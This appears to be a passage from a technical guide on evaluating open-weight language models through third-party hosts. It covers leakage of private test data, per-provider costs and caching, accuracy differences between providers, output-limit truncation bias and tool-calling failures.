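Government evaluators face the same timing problem as other evaluators. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, according to TechInformed. They could not have downloaded the model, so they must have used Moonshot's service or some other access that depended on the company. One of their tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts. A provider that stored those conversations would have a detailed record of how the simulated network was built. Once a model's weights are public, government evaluators can avoid this by running the model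 on their own machines.

### Does poor hosting make open models look worse?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Hosting could be part of the reason, because bad hosts would lower open models' scores mainly on private tests. Evaluators with private tests often run open models on third-party hosts, some of which lower the scores, but run closed models through the developer or one of its few partners. Public benchmarks don't need to be kept from the developer, so evaluators can run an open model on its developer's own service or quote the developer's results.

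Another possible explanation for the same pattern is that developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles public benchmarks, deliberately or because they filter their data less carefully. In that case, the public scores are too high and the private ones are about right.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap between open and closed models hosting could explain. Suppose the best closed models gain 3 points a month on some private benchmark, and an open model would score 60% if served perfectly. On a typical host that achieves 98% of the reference score, the open model gets 58.8% and looks less than two weeks further behind. On a bad host that achieves 75%, it gets 45% and looks five months further behind. If one host in ten is that bad, the rest are typical, and the evaluator picks at random, the average loss is about 2.6 points, or a little under a month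 of progress.

Hosting could account for a four-month difference only if it lowered the model's score by an average of 12 points, or a fifth, across the private benchmarks. Only the worst endpoints in the Endpoint Accuracy Index lose that much, and those are the ones evaluators are most likely to catch. On such an endpoint, a model known to score 80% on GPQA-Diamond would score 64%, and an evaluator who tries to reproduce the known score, as Epoch AI does, would notice.

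This check is less likely to catch faults that short public questions don't trigger. A FrontierMath problem can take far more reasoning than a GPQA-Diamond question, so an output limit that didn't affect the check can cut off answers in the real test. METR's long agent tasks depend on tool calls, which GPQA-Diamond doesn't test. Hosts may also serve new models less well than older ones. The loss on difficult private tests may therefore be larger than the index suggests, though probably not large enough to explain most of the difference.

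Third-party hosting should not affect ARC Prize's results, because its policy is to use the developer's service. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 60.4% for Moonshot's model on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released a week earlier, scored 92.5%. Kimi K3 might have done better on the public tasks if Moonshot had trained on them, but it solved only 67 of 120, or 56%. The gap on this benchmark therefore seems to be a real difference in ability. This comparison covers only one open-weight model and one kind of puzzle, whereas CAISI used a suite of benchmarks to estimate that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about 8 months behind the frontier.

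Evaluators could check whether the host explains a model's lower scores on their private questions by sending public and private questions of similar difficulty through the same host. A bad host would lower both scores, so if the model still did worse on the private questions, the host would not be the cause. They could also rerun a private test on their own hardware to see whether the score rises. Until more evaluators run these checks, the most reasonable estimate is that hosting adds weeks to the apparent lag of open models on average, and occasionally several months, when a bad endpoint goes unnoticed.

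### A worked choice

Suppose an evaluator in Britain wants to test Kimi K3 on 300 private science questions, without giving it tools. Moonshot, which trained the model, is based in Beijing, and the evaluator has no contract with it and little prospect of enforcing one there. That rules out Moonshot's own service for the private questions, but the evaluator can still use a copy of the model on someone else's server. That copy has no connection to Moonshot, and without tools or internet access it can only answer the questions.

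The evaluator next chooses between a third-party host and its own machines. If a leak would be dangerous, for example because the questions describe how to make a weapon, the evaluator should run the model on its own machines despite the expense. For ordinary science questions that must stay out of training data, a host with good terms is enough.

All of Kimi K3's endpoints in the Endpoint Accuracy Index score close to the reference, so the evaluator can choose among them mainly by their data terms. The evaluator should get written confirmation from the host, not just a general statement on a website, that zero retention covers this model and this account and binds any subcontractor whose machines the host uses. The host should also state in writing what happens to prompts that a safety filter flags.

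Before sending anything private, the evaluator runs GPQA-Diamond four times on the chosen host and four times on Moonshot's service. Four runs on each are enough to detect a gap of about 3 points if the model's answers are fairly consistent. The questions are public, so Moonshot can see them without harm. The evaluator should also run a few dozen long public problems on both services, to reveal any cutoff that shorter questions would not trigger.

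If the host passes, the evaluator sends the private questions only to that host. If the model scores 40% on 300 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/300), or 2.8 points. A host at 97% of the reference would have lowered the score by only about 1.2 points, so the choice of questions adds more uncertainty than the choice of host.

The evaluator might also hold back 100 of the questions so that no provider sees them until a later model needs testing. If that model did much better on the 200 used questions than on the 100 fresh ones, a leak would be a likely cause. But the standard error of that difference is about 6 points for a model that scores around 50%, so only a gap of 12 points or more would be convincing. Holding questions back also raises the standard error of today's score from 2.8 to 3.5 points, but that loss of precision is probably worth accepting for a test that the evaluator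 plans to use for years.

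## What an evaluation costs at different providers

In November 2026, an evaluator who ran 500 typical tasks four times each on gpt-oss-120b would have paid about $145 at the cheapest of 15 providers and $1,520 at the most expensive. The expensive provider was much faster but no more accurate. The bill also depends on the kind of task, so it can differ a lot from an estimate based on list prices.

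### The cost formula

Most providers quote three prices per million tokens: for input, cached input and output. Cached input is text at the start of a request that the provider has processed recently, so it can reuse the earlier computation and usually charges less. One run of one task costs

(U × p₁ + C × p₂ + O × p₃) / 1,000,000

where U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens in all the run's requests, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their prices. Output includes reasoning. The cost of the evaluation is the sum over all tasks and repeats, plus any charge for failed attempts. Tools can add fees of their own. OpenAI's *Pricing*, for example, lists a charge of $10 per 1,000 web searches.

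The table applies the formula to two invented hosts of the same model. The science question has 300 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, mostly reasoning. The agent task starts with a 5,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, including 300 written by the model.

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.50 |
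| Cached input price | $0.10 | $0.50 (no discount) |
| Output price | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Blended price | $0.67 | $0.65 |
| Cost of one science question | $0.040 | $0.020 |
| Cost of one agent task | $0.26 | $0.77 |

The blended price is a single figure for comparing hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calculates it by assuming seven cached and two uncached input tokens for every output token. The two hosts have almost the same blended price, but host B charges half as much for the science question and three times as much for the agent task. An evaluator should therefore estimate the cost from the token counts of a small trial run.

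### Why caching matters so much for agents

A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent's scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every step. In the example, the scaffold sends 1.475 million input tokens over the agent task, but only 54,000 are new, and the other 96% repeat the previous request. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that took 100 steps would send 3.7 times as much as one that took 50.

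Real agents follow this pattern. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 runs of open models on software tasks, in which 94% to 98% of input tokens could come from the cache. It also cites bills from 8,058 sessions with two commercial coding agents, in which cached input made up about 59% of the cost even after the discount. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) tracks one developer who used Claude for 28 days. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, and the bill was $8,785. Without caching, it would have been $77,059.

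The size of the caching discount can therefore matter more than the list price. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but Anthropic charges $0.25 per million cached tokens and OpenAI charges $1.00. If both models used the same number of tokens, the agent task would cost about $1.78 on Fable 5.1 and $2.85 on Astra, including both companies' fees for adding text to the cache.

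An evaluator gets the caching discount only if the start of each request exactly matches the start of an earlier one. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Break the Cache* with web research agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their baseline prompts began with a unique identifier, which prevented any reuse. Compared with that baseline, the best cache setting for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of its prompt also prevents reuse.

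Cached text also expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if a tool takes longer than that, the evaluator pays to store the whole history again on the next request. For a history of 50,000 tokens on Fable 5.1, that costs about $0.63 instead of a little over one cent. An aggregator that switches hosts mid-task causes the same loss, because the new host has not processed the earlier text.

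The cheapest scaffold at one provider may be expensive at another. Some scaffolds delete old tool results to keep requests short, which can raise the bill if the provider discounts cached input. The cache can't be used for text that comes after a deletion, so the provider has to process that text again at full price. Suppose cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input, and a scaffold deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them. According to Yang and colleagues, the deletion saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further requests. When they hid all but the latest ten tool results, costs for two models fell by 19% and 25% without a cache discount, but rose by 116% and 87% with one.

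Trial runs can also give misleading costs if they run at the same time. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, an agent with extra code in its prompt seemed to cost 8% more than one without it, but the real difference was 36%. The measured cost was too low because some of the agent's requests had reused text that other runs had just put in the cache.

### Batch discounts, rate limits and time

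OpenAI and Anthropic both halve their token prices for batch processing, in which the evaluator submits many requests together and collects the answers later. UK AISI's *Batch Mode* explains how Inspect can send requests to the batch services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Together AI. Batches typically finish within an hour but can take up to 24 hours. At Together AI, jobs for popular models occasionally take longer, and the company asks customers to wait at least 72 hours before contacting support. OpenAI also offers faster responses through its Fast mode, which doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra.

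Batches suit question-and-answer tests because the evaluator can send every question at once. An agent has to see each result before it takes the next step, so a 50-step task needs 50 batches in a row. That would take about two days at an hour per batch, or 50 days if every batch took the full 24 hours.

Without batches, the elapsed time is the number of runs times the time per run, divided by how many run at once. Rate limits cap how many can run at once, and can also cap tokens directly. For example, 2,000 runs of the example agent task send 2.95 billion input tokens, which would take about 25 hours under a limit of 2 million tokens per minute if cached tokens count towards it. It is worth checking with the provider whether they do.

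### One model at 15 providers

Artificial Analysis publishes the cost per task of running its Intelligence Index, a set of nine evaluations covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table shows its figures for gpt-oss-120b in November 2026 and the cost of running 500 such tasks four times each. A short multiple-choice test would cost less, and a long agent evaluation more.

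| Provider | Cost per task | 2,000 runs | Minutes per task | Failed requests | Accuracy (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.0727 | $145 | 11.0 | 11.9% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | $0.0868 | $174 | 86.0 | 31.6% | 98% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | $240 | 4.9 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Novita | $0.12 | $240 | 7.0 | 1.0% | 93% |
| Parasail | $0.17 | $340 | 7.3 | 0.0% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | $420 | 6.3 | 0.0% | 78% |
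| Baseten | $0.24 | $480 | 6.6 | 0.9% | 100% |
| Groq | $0.32 | $640 | 3.7 | 4.7% | 90% |
| Amazon Bedrock | $0.35 | $700 | 11.2 | 3.4% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | $0.35 | $700 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 97% |
| Nebius | $0.35 | $700 | 5.9 | 7.8% | 102% |
| Together AI | $0.35 | $700 | 16.6 | 7.3% | 81% |
| Scaleway | $0.39 | $780 | 10.3 | 0.0% | 98% |
| SambaNova | $0.49 | $980 | 3.0 | 2.2% | 99% |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | $1,520 | 0.9 | 0.7% | 92% |

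The two cheapest providers also have the most failed requests. If a share f of attempts fails and the evaluator retries each run until it succeeds, the average number of attempts per run is 1/(1 − f), which is 1.14 at CoreWeave and 1.46 at DeepInfra. If every failed attempt cost as much as a complete run, CoreWeave's total would rise to $165 and DeepInfra's to $254, which is more than Crusoe's $240. The real increase is probably smaller, because providers don't usually charge for requests they reject. It also depends on whether the scaffold resends only the failed step, which adds little cost, or restarts the whole task, which means paying for the earlier steps again.

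Some runs will still fail if the evaluator limits retries. With three retries and independent failures, about 1% of runs at DeepInfra (0.316⁴), or 20 of the 2,000, would fail all four attempts. At CoreWeave, the expected number is less than one. In practice, failures tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so the evaluator may need to wait longer between attempts.

Speed differs even more than price. With 50 tasks running at once, 2,000 runs would take 36 minutes at Cerebras, about 7 hours at CoreWeave and 57 hours at DeepInfra. If DeepInfra's rate limits allowed only ten tasks at once, the evaluation would take 12 days. DeepInfra's time per task is partly due to failed requests, which Artificial Analysis counts as a speed of zero, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

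### Does paying more buy accuracy?

For gpt-oss-120b, cost per task and accuracy are almost uncorrelated across the 15 providers (correlation −0.08). The five cheapest average 98% of the reference score, and the other ten average 94%. Google Vertex costs almost twice as much as Crusoe and scores 22 points lower. Cerebras returns answers about 12 times as fast as CoreWeave, which is valuable for an interactive product but matters much less for an evaluation that can run overnight.

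GLM-5.2 had an even wider range of prices. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found a 25.5-fold difference in blended price among 18 providers. Scaleway was the most expensive, at $4.37 per task, but scored only 75% of the reference, while FriendliAI scored 100% at $0.87. The cheapest endpoint with an accuracy result, DeepInfra's at $0.37, had the lowest score, 73%. Price is therefore no guide to accuracy, so an evaluator has to check accuracy separately and can then choose the cheapest endpoint that passes.

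A fault can make an endpoint look cheap. If host A in the earlier example stopped the model after 5,000 of its 10,000 output tokens, the science question would cost $0.020, the same as at host B, instead of $0.040. The bill would be lower only because the model did less reasoning. The worst endpoints in Artificial Analysis' accuracy index also had low token counts, so a bill well below the estimate is a reason to check how many tokens the endpoint produced. Published costs may not show this effect, because Artificial Analysis doesn't specify in its definition whether it counts tokens separately at each endpoint.

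### Savings from switching between hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li et al., May 2026) examined prices and performance using request logs, price lists and continuous speed measurements that AI Ping collected from October to December 2025. For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5% of the developer's own price, while their speeds varied much more.

Most hosts charge similar prices, but a few charge far more or less, and the 25.5-fold difference compares only the two extremes. Of the 15 GLM-5.2 endpoints with a listed cost per task, eight were between $0.65 and $0.88.

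Li and colleagues also estimated how much customers could save by switching between hosts. They used about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with more than 1 billion input tokens and 660 million output tokens. These requests would have cost 7,355 yuan at the developer's prices, but cost 4,577 yuan, or 37.8% less, when AI Ping chose the host. The comparison leaves out the cost of retries, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper hosts gave equally good answers, so some of the saving could have come from truncated responses. An evaluator would not want to mix hosts within one evaluation, but could get much of the same saving by using one cheap, accurate host throughout.

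### When renting GPUs pays

All the prices above are for serverless endpoints, where customers pay per token. An evaluator who rents GPUs pays by the hour, whether or not the machine is busy. Renting is cheaper if the machine completes more runs per hour than

hourly rent ÷ serverless cost per run

In mid-2026 an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU, rented for $3.70 to $5.90 an hour, according to Peng and colleagues. Artificial Analysis used eight of them for its reference deployment of GLM-5.3, which would cost $30 to $47 an hour at those rates. Suppose GLM-5.2 needs the same hardware and a good host charges $0.87 per task. To match that price, the rented machine would have to complete 34 to 54 tasks an hour. If each task takes 15 minutes, it would have to run 9 to 14 at once, which such a machine can easily do.

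A single B200 is enough to run gpt-oss-120b. The model's 120 billion weights take up roughly 70 GB at about 4.5 bits each, and the GPU has about 190 GB of memory. To beat even CoreWeave's price, the GPU has to complete 51 to 81 tasks an hour.

These figures assume that the machine is always busy. Peng and colleagues show how much this affects the cost. After the month with Claude, their developer used GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware for another 28 days. Reserving four GPUs around the clock would have cost $10,752 at market rates, 22% more than the Claude bill. If the developer had paid for only 160 hours and coworkers had used the rest, the cost would have fallen to $2,560. The Claude setup processed 17 times as many tokens, so these costs are not directly comparable.

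If the rented machine completes 100 GLM-5.2 tasks an hour, the 2,000 runs take 20 hours and cost about $590 to $940, compared with $1,740 at the serverless host. But setting up the machine also takes staff time, and one or two days of an engineer's work could use up the whole saving. For gpt-oss-120b, the entire evaluation costs $145 at CoreWeave, so there is little to save. Renting saves money when an evaluator has many evaluations of the same model ready to run, or when the accurate hosts are expensive. It rarely does for a single small test, or while someone is still debugging the scaffold and the GPUs sit idle.

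### What a limited budget does to the score

Suppose an evaluator has $500 and a benchmark of 500 tasks. The model always solves 225 of them, never solves 125, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 150, so its true average is 60%. The table shows how many complete runs $500 buys at each of three providers of gpt-oss-120b, ignoring differences in accuracy between them.

| Provider | Runs for $500 | Standard error on these 500 tasks | Standard error for all tasks of this kind |
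|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 13 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Baseten | 4 | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Cerebras | 1 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

The smaller errors apply when the evaluator compares two models on the same tasks. If both models' scores are equally noisy, a gap between them has to exceed about 3.4 points to be statistically significant with one run of each model, and about 1 point with 13 runs of each.

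The larger errors apply when the score is meant to show how well the model does on such tasks in general. Repeating the same tasks barely reduces these errors, so an evaluator with more tasks available should add tasks instead of runs. Running 2,000 different tasks once each costs the same as running 500 tasks four times each, but reduces the standard error from 1.9 to 1.1 points.

The same budget buys eight runs at Novita, with a standard error of 0.4 points on these tasks. But if Novita lowers the model's score as much as it does in the Endpoint Accuracy Index, the model will score about 56% instead of 60%. Four runs at Baseten would give a noisier score that is probably closer to the true one. Crusoe charges the same as Novita and matches the reference, so eight runs there would be better than either.

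## Context windows and output limits

In late 2026 Databricks offered Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a context window of 205,000 tokens, while the ten other providers that Artificial Analysis compared offered 1 million. Both are long enough for a multiple-choice question, but the smaller window can be too short for a long agent task. Output limits cause more trouble in ordinary evaluations. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and if it reaches the limit first, the evaluator usually marks the question wrong.

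### Why providers offer less than the model supports

While a model generates text, the inference engine stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. This store, the key-value cache, takes up GPU memory. In gpt-oss-120b, 18 of the 36 layers attend to the whole text, and each stores 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 37 kilobytes per token, or 4.8 GB for a full window of 131,072 tokens.

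A B200 GPU has about 120 GB left after loading this model's weights, enough for about 25 full-length conversations or 100 conversations of 32,000 tokens. How many fit matters because the engine processes them together, reading the weights from memory once for all of them. A few very long conversations can use memory that would hold many short ones, yet hosts often charge the same price per token for both. A provider that caps the length can serve more customers from the same hardware.

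Even a careful deployment may have a reduced context window. Most hosts offer GLM-5.3 with a window of 1 million tokens, but Artificial Analysis set its own reference deployment to 262,144, which is more than its tests need. Some providers instead keep separate servers for long requests, but a request may then be sent to the wrong type of server.

### Advertised, requested and applied limits

The longest response an endpoint can give is the smallest of three numbers:

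min(M, L, W − I)

where M is the output limit in the evaluator's request, L is the provider's own output limit, W is the context window and I is the length of the input. OpenAI lists 131,072 tokens as both the context window and the output limit of gpt-oss-120b, so a response could reach the output limit only if the prompt were empty. On a test with 100,000 tokens of documents per question, the model has about 31,000 tokens left for its reasoning and answer.

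The values of L and W that a provider advertises may differ from the ones it applies. In its late-2025 comparison of providers, Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, FriendliAI and Cerebras cut responses off below their advertised output limits, even though Epoch had asked for more. Li and colleagues found the same problem with context windows, and recorded the observed window wherever it differed from the published one.

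Some providers' output limits were also too low for the test. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond. Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras could not supply that many, so Epoch AI left them out of that test. Most answers are far shorter. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the same 198 questions and found that only 9.1% of its attempts were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens. A trial run on a handful of questions can therefore easily miss a limit that affects the full test.

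All 15 providers of gpt-oss-120b in the Endpoint Accuracy Index now list a context window of 128,000 or 131,000 tokens. An evaluator can't infer the output limit from that figure and has to look it up or measure it.

A mistake in the evaluator's own request can also cause truncated output. In *Output truncated without reason*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user wrote `max_token` instead of `max_tokens`, so the intended limit probably never took effect. The user's server also had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which would have cut off longer responses even with the right spelling.

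A timeout can also limit output. Some of Epoch AI's requests failed because they hit a default 10-minute timeout. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, CoreWeave generated about 33 tokens per second in August 2026. At that speed, a response can reach only about 20,000 tokens in 10 minutes, whatever the provider's stated limit. An evaluator who uses a slow, cheap endpoint should raise the timeout before starting.

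### What an endpoint does at the limit

An error is the most convenient response to an oversized request because the evaluator can see it. Some endpoints reject any request whose input length plus output limit exceeds the context window. An evaluator who always sets the output limit to its maximum can therefore get errors on long prompts, even when the answers would have been short.

An endpoint may drop part of the input without warning. The model then answers a question about documents it never received, and the result looks like poor comprehension. Artificial Analysis lists input truncation among the reasons an endpoint might fail its long-document test.

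If the input fits but the response is too long, the endpoint stops the model partway through. The evaluator may then receive only part of an answer, or none if the model was still reasoning, because many endpoints return the reasoning separately. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer describes occasionally getting blank replies with no error message from gpt-oss-120b through Groq. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the output limit helped, which suggests that the model had used all its tokens on reasoning.

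Some blank responses have causes other than a low output limit. Epoch AI also received empty or shortened responses from AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) that had not reached the limit, so raising it would not have fixed them.

### How truncation biases a score

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of an output limit by changing nothing else. Verma ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test:

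| Output limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

With a 256-token output limit, the model was marked correct on more questions than it finished answering, so the scorer must have found correct answers in some of the incomplete responses. In a separate sweep, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the score almost unchanged and increased the average response from 290 to 293 tokens. Providers charge for the tokens a model generates, so a generous limit costs little unless some responses reach it.

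These limits would be far too low for a current reasoning model, but the same thing happens with higher limits. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model averaged 62.4% on a set of mathematics benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048. The lower limit cut off nearly every response on the two competition benchmarks, AIME and AMC. The model did better on MATH-500, where many problems have short solutions.

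Harder questions generally take longer to answer, so truncation doesn't remove answers at random. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives short answers to 70 of them, of which 85% are correct, and long answers to the other 30, of which 50% are correct. Its score is

0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 50% = 74.5%.

If an output limit cuts off 20 of the long answers on a 100-question test, the model's score falls from 74.5% to 64.5%. It falls by 10 points rather than 20 because the model would have got half of those questions wrong anyway.

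Leaving out the 20 unfinished questions makes the score too high, because the remaining 80 are easier on average. The model gets 64.5 of those 80 right, or 80.6%, which is further above the true score than 70% would be below it. Without knowing how the model would have done on the missing 20, the evaluator can say only that its score without the limit would have been between 64.5% and 84.5%.

The coding tests in *GVS5H* (2026) show how a token limit can change a comparison between models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% with a limit of 128,000 tokens and 70.0% with 250,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 70.4% and never reached 128,000 tokens in 500 attempts. Luna leads by 3.6 points when both models have the lower limit, but by only 0.4 points when Qwen has more room to finish.

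A reasoning model whose output is cut off can score lower than the same model without reasoning. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model got 67% of questions right when it answered directly, but only 17% when a limit interrupted its reasoning. The model had probably worked out more answers than it was able to write down. Carlon and colleagues tested this idea by stopping Qwen3-14B partway through its reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, and measuring which option it favoured. After 2,048 tokens, it favoured the right option 70.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% when it could finish. An ordinary output limit cuts the model off before it can give that answer.

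### Limits in the Endpoint Accuracy Index

When Artificial Analysis launched its index in August 2026, output limits were the main problem it reported for GLM-5.2. It said the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the hard-reasoning test because they cut responses off before the model finished reasoning. Such an endpoint could still have an index of 83%, so evaluators planning to run difficult math or science questions should check the hard-reasoning result separately.

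The context window is a poor guide to the index:

| Model | Endpoint | Context window | Accuracy (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Nebius | 432,000 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | CoreWeave | 262,000 | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | Together AI | 262,000 | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | Scaleway | 262,000 | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | DeepInfra | 1,050,000 | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | Databricks | 205,000 | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Ten others | 1,000,000 | 97% to 101% |

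The same is true of GLM-5.3. According to Artificial Analysis, its endpoint with the smallest context window (164,000 tokens) scores 97%, while two endpoints with 1-million-token windows score 73% and 77%.

The index doesn't test very long inputs. Its long-document questions are about 100,000 tokens each, which fits in every context window in the table. A high score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee that an endpoint can handle 300,000 tokens, even if its advertised limit is 1 million.

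For gpt-oss-120b, though, the same questions nearly fill the window, and Artificial Analysis found that restricted windows cut off some of the long-document tasks. In August 2026 Cloudflare offered the model with 116,000 tokens, which would leave about 16,000 for reasoning and the answer, half of what the full window would leave. Cloudflare had the lowest index for the model at the time, 70%. The small window probably contributed, but other factors must matter too, because Google scored only 72% with the full window.

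### Agent runs

An agent's conversation grows with every step, so it can exceed a context window that easily held the original task. The agent task used earlier to estimate costs starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step. It would fill Databricks' 205,000-token window for Kimi K3 after 200 steps and a 1-million-token window after 995.

Many scaffolds avoid this by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Suppose a scaffold summarises whenever the conversation reaches 80% of the window, and each time keeps the original prompt and a 10,000-token summary. Over 400 steps, it would summarise four times with a window of 131,000 tokens, twice with 205,000 and never with 1 million. Each summary can lose a detail that the agent needs later, such as an error message or the reason it abandoned an approach. Summarising also prevents the provider from reusing most of its cached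 text, which raises the cost of the next step.

Summarising can help, because some models work better once old material is removed from the context. But two runs that summarise at different points follow different procedures, even if the scaffold's code is identical. If the scaffold takes its window size from the model's specifications instead of the endpoint's, it may not summarise in time. On the 205,000-token endpoint, a scaffold set for 1 million tokens would continue without summarising until the provider rejected a request, and the task would probably count as a failure.

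The output limit also applies to each step. In *GVS5H*, a model working alone failed the task if it reached the limit without producing valid code. When a scaffold managed the model, it started a new round instead. Part of a scaffold's advantage on an endpoint with a low output limit can therefore come from recovering after truncation.

### Signs of a limit

Most APIs return a finish reason with each response, usually "stop" if the model ended the response itself and "length" if it reached a token limit. The share of responses marked "length" is the truncation rate, which Verma treats as the main diagnostic. It should be close to zero before anyone interprets the score as a measure of ability.

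Finish reasons can be missing or wrong, so the evaluator should also plot the number of output tokens per response. Response lengths normally vary, so a cluster at one value, such as 16,384 or 32,768, suggests that a limit is cutting responses off. Blank responses and missing final answers are also signs of this, especially if they are concentrated among the hardest questions. To detect dropped input, the evaluator can compare the provider's reported input token count with a local count from the model's own tokeniser. A much lower figure from the provider suggests that part of the prompt never reached the model.

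*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checks whether truncation matters by multiplying the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between finished and unfinished responses. It flags any result of at least 4 percentage points. In the 100-question example, this gives 20% × 80.6%, or about 16 points. The true loss was only 10 points because the unfinished questions were harder than the rest. The check can therefore overstate the loss, but a small result suggests that truncation had little effect.

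Someone should also read a few of the responses that reached the limit. Epoch AI occasionally saw models repeat part of a response endlessly, and the only result the 4-point check flagged came from a model that kept producing strings of accent marks. A higher limit would only make such responses more expensive. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that, for one small reasoning model, most responses longer than 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. If the same loops appear on a well-configured deployment, they are the model's own failures and should count against it.

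### What to do about a limit

If another provider's limits are high enough, the best choice is to rerun the whole test there. Rerunning only the truncated questions would combine results from two endpoints in one score and give the model a second attempt at some questions.

When no suitable alternative exists, the evaluator can lower the limit for every model. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) limited every model to about 120,000 tokens of news articles so that none had more information than another, although some could have read 1 million. Lowering the output limit works less well because it favours models that write less. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so equal limits don't allow quite the same amount of text.

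The best reasoning effort may also be different when the output limit is lower. Carlon and colleagues found that the two gpt-oss models' answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate after finished low- or medium-effort reasoning than after high-effort reasoning stopped at the same length. An evaluator with a tight limit should therefore try medium effort before assuming that the highest setting is best, and should report the effort setting with the score.

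The evaluator can also keep the result and report that the output was capped. This makes sense when readers want to know how well that endpoint works, or when nobody offers the model with a higher limit. Verma recommends publishing the requested limit, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit and the conditions that stop generation. Some evaluators already publish part of this. For example, Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists the provider, an output limit of 131,072 tokens and the reasoning effort alongside the model's scores. If the limit in the 100-question example were 16,000 tokens, the evaluator could report the score as "64.5% with a 16,000-token output limit; 20% of responses were cut off".

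## Tool calling, request formats and settings

In November 2025, Moonshot AI sent the same 4,000 requests to its own Kimi K2 service and to other companies' endpoints for the model. Every tool call from Moonshot's service had the correct form, but at Together AI, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volc, more than a quarter did not. Agents act through tool calls, so they would probably have scored lower at those hosts.

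### The stages of a tool call

Suppose an agent has to find a museum's opening hours. It has a search tool with one required argument, `queries`, which must be a list of phrases. The table lists the stages of one search, with an example of a failure at each.

| Stage | What should happen | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The evaluator's request gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments | The provider doesn't support tools and ignores the description |
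| Chat template | The provider's software writes the description into the prompt in the model's own format | The template leaves out the argument types, so the model has to guess them |
| Generated text | The model writes the call between special markers | The model writes `queries` as a single phrase instead of a list |
| Parser | The provider's software finds the markers and extracts the call | The parser looks for a different model's markers and leaves the call in the ordinary text |
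| Structured call | The API returns the tool's name, the arguments and an ID, with the finish reason "tool_calls" | The finish reason is "stop", so the scaffold ends the task |
| Result | The scaffold runs the search and returns the result with the same ID | The ID doesn't match, so the provider rejects the next request |
| Next turn | The model receives the result along with its own earlier reasoning | The reasoning is missing, so the model has to plan again |

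Few of these failures produce an error message, and they add up over a long task. If 1% of calls fail and any failure ends the task, an agent completes 50 calls only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Many scaffolds reduce this loss by reporting a malformed call to the model and letting it retry, but retrying doesn't help if the parser fails on every call of the same kind.

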